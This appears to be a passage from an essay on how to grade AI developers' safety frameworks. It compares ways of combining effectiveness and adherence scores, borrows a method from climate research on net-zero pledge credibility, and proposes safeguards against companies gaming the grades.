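Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks went up, even though the institute's first recommendation to the company was to reverse its retreat on pausing. This doesn't mean the reviewers approved of the retreat, since they read the new RSP together with Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which covers cyberattacks and manipulation, and gave credit for outside reviews of the Risk Reports. The panel had also changed, with two members leaving and one joining.

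Even if the reviewers had failed Anthropic's frameworks outright, its overall score would have dropped by only about 0.45, to 2.21, just behind OpenAI's 2.28, because the overall grade is a simple average of six domains. A single promise counts for even less in SaferAI's method, which has 65 criteria, so one of average weight is worth about 1.5 percentage points.

### Averages, products and exponents

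A grader who wants adherence to count for more has to decide how to combine it with effectiveness. Suppose framework X scores 0.9 for effectiveness and 0.3 for adherence, and framework Y scores 0.5 and 0.7. These are less extreme versions of Alder's and Birch's promises, respectively.

| Method | X | Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 | Tie |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.35 | Y |
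| Product, with effectiveness given a weight of 2 | 0.54 | 0.70 | Y |
| Effectiveness squared × adherence | 0.243 | 0.175 | X |
| Effectiveness × adherence squared | 0.081 | 0.245 | Y |

An average lets a high score in one category offset a very low one in the other. A perfect framework that the developer was certain to ignore would score 1.0 for effectiveness and 0 in the other category, for an average of 0.5. Giving effectiveness more than half the weight would break the tie in favour of X, but it would make this problem worse.

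Multiplying stringency by realism avoids this problem, because a commitment that scores zero on either one gets a grade of zero. The product is also the expected reduction in risk, assuming a broken promise is worth nothing.

The formula in Alaga and colleagues' footnote also multiplies the category scores together, with a weight on each. It is meant to discourage low scores in any category and to let a grader treat some categories as more important. It achieves only the first aim, because the weights change every total by the same factor. Doubling the weight on effectiveness raises X's score from 0.27 to 0.54 and Y's from 0.35 to 0.70, so Y stays ahead by the same proportion.

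Exponents can change the ranking. Squaring effectiveness reduces X's 0.9 to 0.81 but cuts Y's 0.5 to 0.25, so X moves ahead. The two frameworks tie when the exponent on effectiveness is about 1.44. A grader who cares more about adherence can apply the exponent to adherence instead.

Choosing an exponent means making a claim about how safeguards work, even though it looks like a technical setting. Squaring effectiveness makes half of the protection worth only a quarter of the benefit, which might be fair for theft by a foreign state and quite wrong for misuse by amateurs. If the original scores already measure the share of risk removed, squaring them counts the same shortfall twice. A grader should choose exponents separately for each danger and publish them before seeing which company they help.

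Multiplying letter grades causes another problem, because the result depends on how the grader turns them into numbers. If A is worth 5, E is worth 1 and F is worth 0, a framework with an A and an F scores 0, while one with two Es scores 1. If each grade is worth one point more, the first framework scores 6 and the second scores 4. Multiplying only makes sense if zero means that the framework would do nothing, or that the developer has no chance of following it.

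The grader should also multiply effectiveness by adherence for each commitment before combining the results. Imagine a framework with two commitments, one very effective (0.9) but very unlikely to be kept (0.1), and the other weak (0.1) but almost certain to be kept (0.9). Effectiveness and adherence both average 0.5, which gives a product of 0.25, but each commitment is worth only 0.09. If the strong commitment were the reliable one, the averages would be the same, but the commitments would be worth 0.81 and 0.01, or 0.41 on average. Grading whole categories hides this difference. Anthropic's 2025 policy partly resembled the first case, since its most demanding promises were the ones the company was least likely to keep.

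Assurance, the rubric's third category, probably doesn't belong in the product. Outside checks matter because they make a developer more likely to comply and help the grader judge how far to trust the other two scores. A grader who has already lowered the adherence score because nobody can check the safeguards would penalise the developer twice by also multiplying by a low assurance score. It would be better to use assurance to decide how wide a range to report. X's adherence might be 0.2 to 0.4 if outsiders can inspect the work, and 0.1 to 0.7 if they can't.

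### How climate researchers discount promises

Climate researchers have a working method for accounting for promises that may not be kept. In the early 2020s, forecasts based only on countries' existing policies put warming by 2100 at about 2.5–3°C. Forecasts that assumed countries would keep every pledge put it at 1.5–2°C. In *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk*, Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues (2023) produced forecasts between these two ranges by judging how believable each country's net-zero target was.

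The researchers asked whether each target was legally binding, whether the country had a credible plan for reaching it, and whether current policies were already set to reduce emissions over the next decade. The European Union did well on all three, so they rated its target higher confidence. About 90% of targets did less well, and they rated these lower or much lower confidence. They then projected the warming five times, counting more of the promises each time.

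| What the projection counts | Median warming this century |
|---|---|
| Current policies only | 2.6°C |
| Also net-zero targets with higher confidence | 2.4°C |
| Also net-zero targets with lower confidence | 2.0°C |
| Also net-zero targets with much lower confidence | 1.9°C |
| Also countries' pledges for 2030 | 1.7°C |

Assuming every promise will be kept lowers the warming forecast by 0.9°C. The net-zero targets that deserve the most confidence account for only 0.2°C of that reduction, and the doubtful ones account for 0.5°C.

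This has some advantages over a grade. Three rough groups are enough, so nobody has to decide whether a country has a 30% or a 40% chance of keeping its word. Countries get no credit for promising what they are already doing, because that is the starting point. Doubtful targets stay in the table, so readers can see what the world would gain if countries made them believable. Rogelj and colleagues don't hold ambition against a country. They point out that targets naturally come before the policies to meet them, and that a target a country is certain to reach isn't ambitious.

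A grader could do much the same with AI developers. The grader would ask whether anything stops the developer from dropping the commitment, whether the commitment has a plan with staff and money behind it, and whether the work has begun. Suppose Alder and Birch have the same security today, good enough to keep out most criminals. If the grader counts only the safeguards already running, the two look identical. If the grader adds the commitments that deserve higher confidence, Birch will also keep out ordinary corporate spies. Alder ranks higher only when the grader counts everything, including its promise to keep out a leading state. A regulator could learn more from those three comparisons than from an A and an E.

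The method won't transfer completely to AI. Climate models can estimate warming from emissions, but no comparable model estimates the probability of catastrophe from safeguards, so the grader would have to describe the results in words, such as who could still steal the AI model. Emission cuts also add up across countries, whereas one careless AI developer might undo the good done by several careful ones.

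The three questions are also untested, because most net-zero targets fall due around mid-century and nobody yet knows whether countries keep the higher-confidence ones more often. Rogelj and colleagues acknowledge that neither a law nor a plan guarantees success. Their temperature estimates are uncertain too, since other models gave results 0.3–0.4°C higher, though the general pattern held.

A developer could also pass the legal question too easily. Since California lets companies rewrite their frameworks, a commitment shouldn't count as binding just because it appears in one. The grader could count a commitment as binding only if the developer must observe a notice period, or get the consent of someone outside the company, before weakening it.

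### One grade or several

Any public grade changes what companies do, so a grader has to think about how a company could improve its grade without becoming safer.

A single grade is easy to report and gives companies something to compete over, but they may look for the easiest way to raise it. In the Future of Life Institute's index, the ten indicators on information sharing count for as much as the four on safety frameworks. One of the ten records whether the company filled in the institute's own survey. The answers are useful, but a company can supply them in a few days without changing any safeguards.

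Commitments are also easy to write. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion. They mean this as encouragement, and it does show that stronger commitments are possible, but a company could reach that score by changing only the text of its framework. They also found that 16 of the 65 top scores belonged to companies outside the five leading developers, and they suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. A grader could therefore give only part of the marks for new text, and the rest once the developer shows a budget, a responsible person or a working safeguard.

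Reporting effectiveness and adherence side by side would show what kind of promise each company has made. It would give Alder a reason to make its promise more believable, and Birch a reason to promise more. But readers might still average the two grades in their heads, as Alaga and colleagues warn, and a company would advertise whichever grade was better. Printing the two as one label, such as "A/E", would make it harder to advertise only the better grade. Publishing the product of the two next to the label would give readers something better than an average.

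A minimum score in each category stops a company from neglecting one of them. With a minimum of 0.4, Y passes and X fails because of its 0.3 for adherence. But X's developer can pass by promising less. If it cuts effectiveness from 0.9 to 0.5 and adherence rises to 0.4, the framework passes even though it is worse, with its product down from 0.27 to 0.20. A grader could prevent this by raising a grade after a revision only if the product also rises. Capping the overall grade instead of failing the company, for example at one letter above its lowest category, would also help, because a developer just below the minimum would have less reason to make cosmetic changes to reach it.

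Grading binding commitments and aspirations separately would let a company set a hard goal without pretending it was certain to reach it. Anthropic's current policy suits this approach because it already lists the company's own plans separately from its recommendations to the industry. But a company could exploit the distinction by calling everything difficult an aspiration, collecting praise for it, and losing nothing when it doesn't happen. It could also fill its list of binding commitments with things it already does.

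So the grader, not the company, should decide whether a goal is an aspiration or a binding commitment, by asking what would happen if the company missed it. Aspirations could earn a separate mark that doesn't count towards the main grade. Binding commitments should earn credit only for what they add to current practice. Birch could still easily get a clean record, but it would need some real aspirations to get a good mark for ambition.

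### Marks that change over time

A developer makes the grader's job easier by stating how confident it is of keeping a commitment. But if the grader believes the stated figure and gives more credit for higher confidence, every developer will claim to be 95% sure. If the grader penalises only overconfidence, developers will understate their confidence and then look good when they succeed.

A scoring rule can discourage both. Let B be the value of the commitment, s the probability that the developer states, and o the outcome, which is 1 if the developer keeps the commitment and 0 if it doesn't. When the commitment falls due, the developer gets:

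B × (2so − s²)

Suppose B is 10 and the developer privately thinks it has an even chance.

| Stated probability | Points if kept | Points if not kept | Average for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | −8.1 | 0.9 |

A developer gets its best grade by saying what it believes. The grade is a form of the Brier score, scaled by the commitment's importance, B, so a developer can't build up a good record from trivial goals. The grader has to set B, or the developer will exaggerate it.

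The rule favours commitments that are likely to be kept, though, because an honest developer earns B × p² on average, where p is the true chance that the commitment is kept. An ambitious commitment with a B of 10 and a p of 0.3 would earn 0.9 points, and a modest one with a B of 4 and a p of 0.9 would earn about 3.2. Their expected effects are much closer, at 3.0 and 3.6. If the rule decided the main grade, it would push developers towards modest promises, so it should only produce a separate mark for forecasting. It also can't score a commitment that never falls due.

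Regrading whenever the text changes removes the reward for deleting a promise after it has been graded, but it is a lot of work. Anthropic published five versions of the RSP between February and July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers worked from a summary of version 3.2, although version 3.3 had taken effect eight days before the institute stopped collecting evidence. Copies with the changes marked make regrading easier, and Anthropic's public list offers them for versions 3.1 to 3.3, but not for 3.0, the largest rewrite.

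A developer that knew the grading dates could publish a strict framework just before one and weaken it just after. Averaging the score over the year would make this help it less. A framework that scored 0.8 for two months and 0.4 for the other ten would get 0.47. The developer could also move a commitment into a document that the grader doesn't read. SaferAI assessed only Anthropic's RSP, while the institute also read the compliance framework, so the same move could affect the two grades differently. A grader can deal with this by tracking each commitment across the company's documents.

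Graders should also judge each model against the version of the framework that was public when the company released the model, even if it was only a draft, though a draft deserves less weight. xAI's draft framework contained capability thresholds that the final version, published in August 2025, left out. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber ability. A grader who checked the model against the August text would have missed this.

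Neither index automatically deducts marks when a developer relaxes a commitment before it falls due. Suppose a grader gives Alder one point a year for a promise, and Alder withdraws the promise after three years. With no deduction, Alder keeps three points for a safeguard it never provided. If the grader deducted ten points, other companies would conclude that it is safer to promise nothing. Deducting about three removes Alder's gain without making it better to promise nothing. Alder could keep a point if the promise had led to work that is still useful, and it should lose more than three if it hid the change.

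Developers would look for ways around this too. They could weaken one important commitment in the same revision as ten small improvements, so that the framework seems better overall. Scoring each change separately would expose that. They could also leave a commitment in place and quietly break it, so a breach has to lower the grade more than a withdrawal would, and the grader needs a way to detect breaches, such as an outside audit or reports from staff.

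If a promise's escape clause was prominent from the start, the grader will already have given the promise less credit, and shouldn't deduct the full amount when the developer uses the clause. If the clause was in a footnote and the company's own summary left it out, using it is closer to withdrawing the promise.

A developer should be able to relax a commitment for some good reasons without lowering its grade, for example if an outside reviewer agrees that the safeguard turned out to be unnecessary. The developer shouldn't be the only one choosing that reviewer.

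A deduction also doesn't affect companies that never made a commitment, such as Mistral, which has no framework to weaken. Unless these companies start from a much lower grade, as they do in the institute's index, a deduction would make Anthropic look worse for dropping a commitment than Mistral does for never making one.
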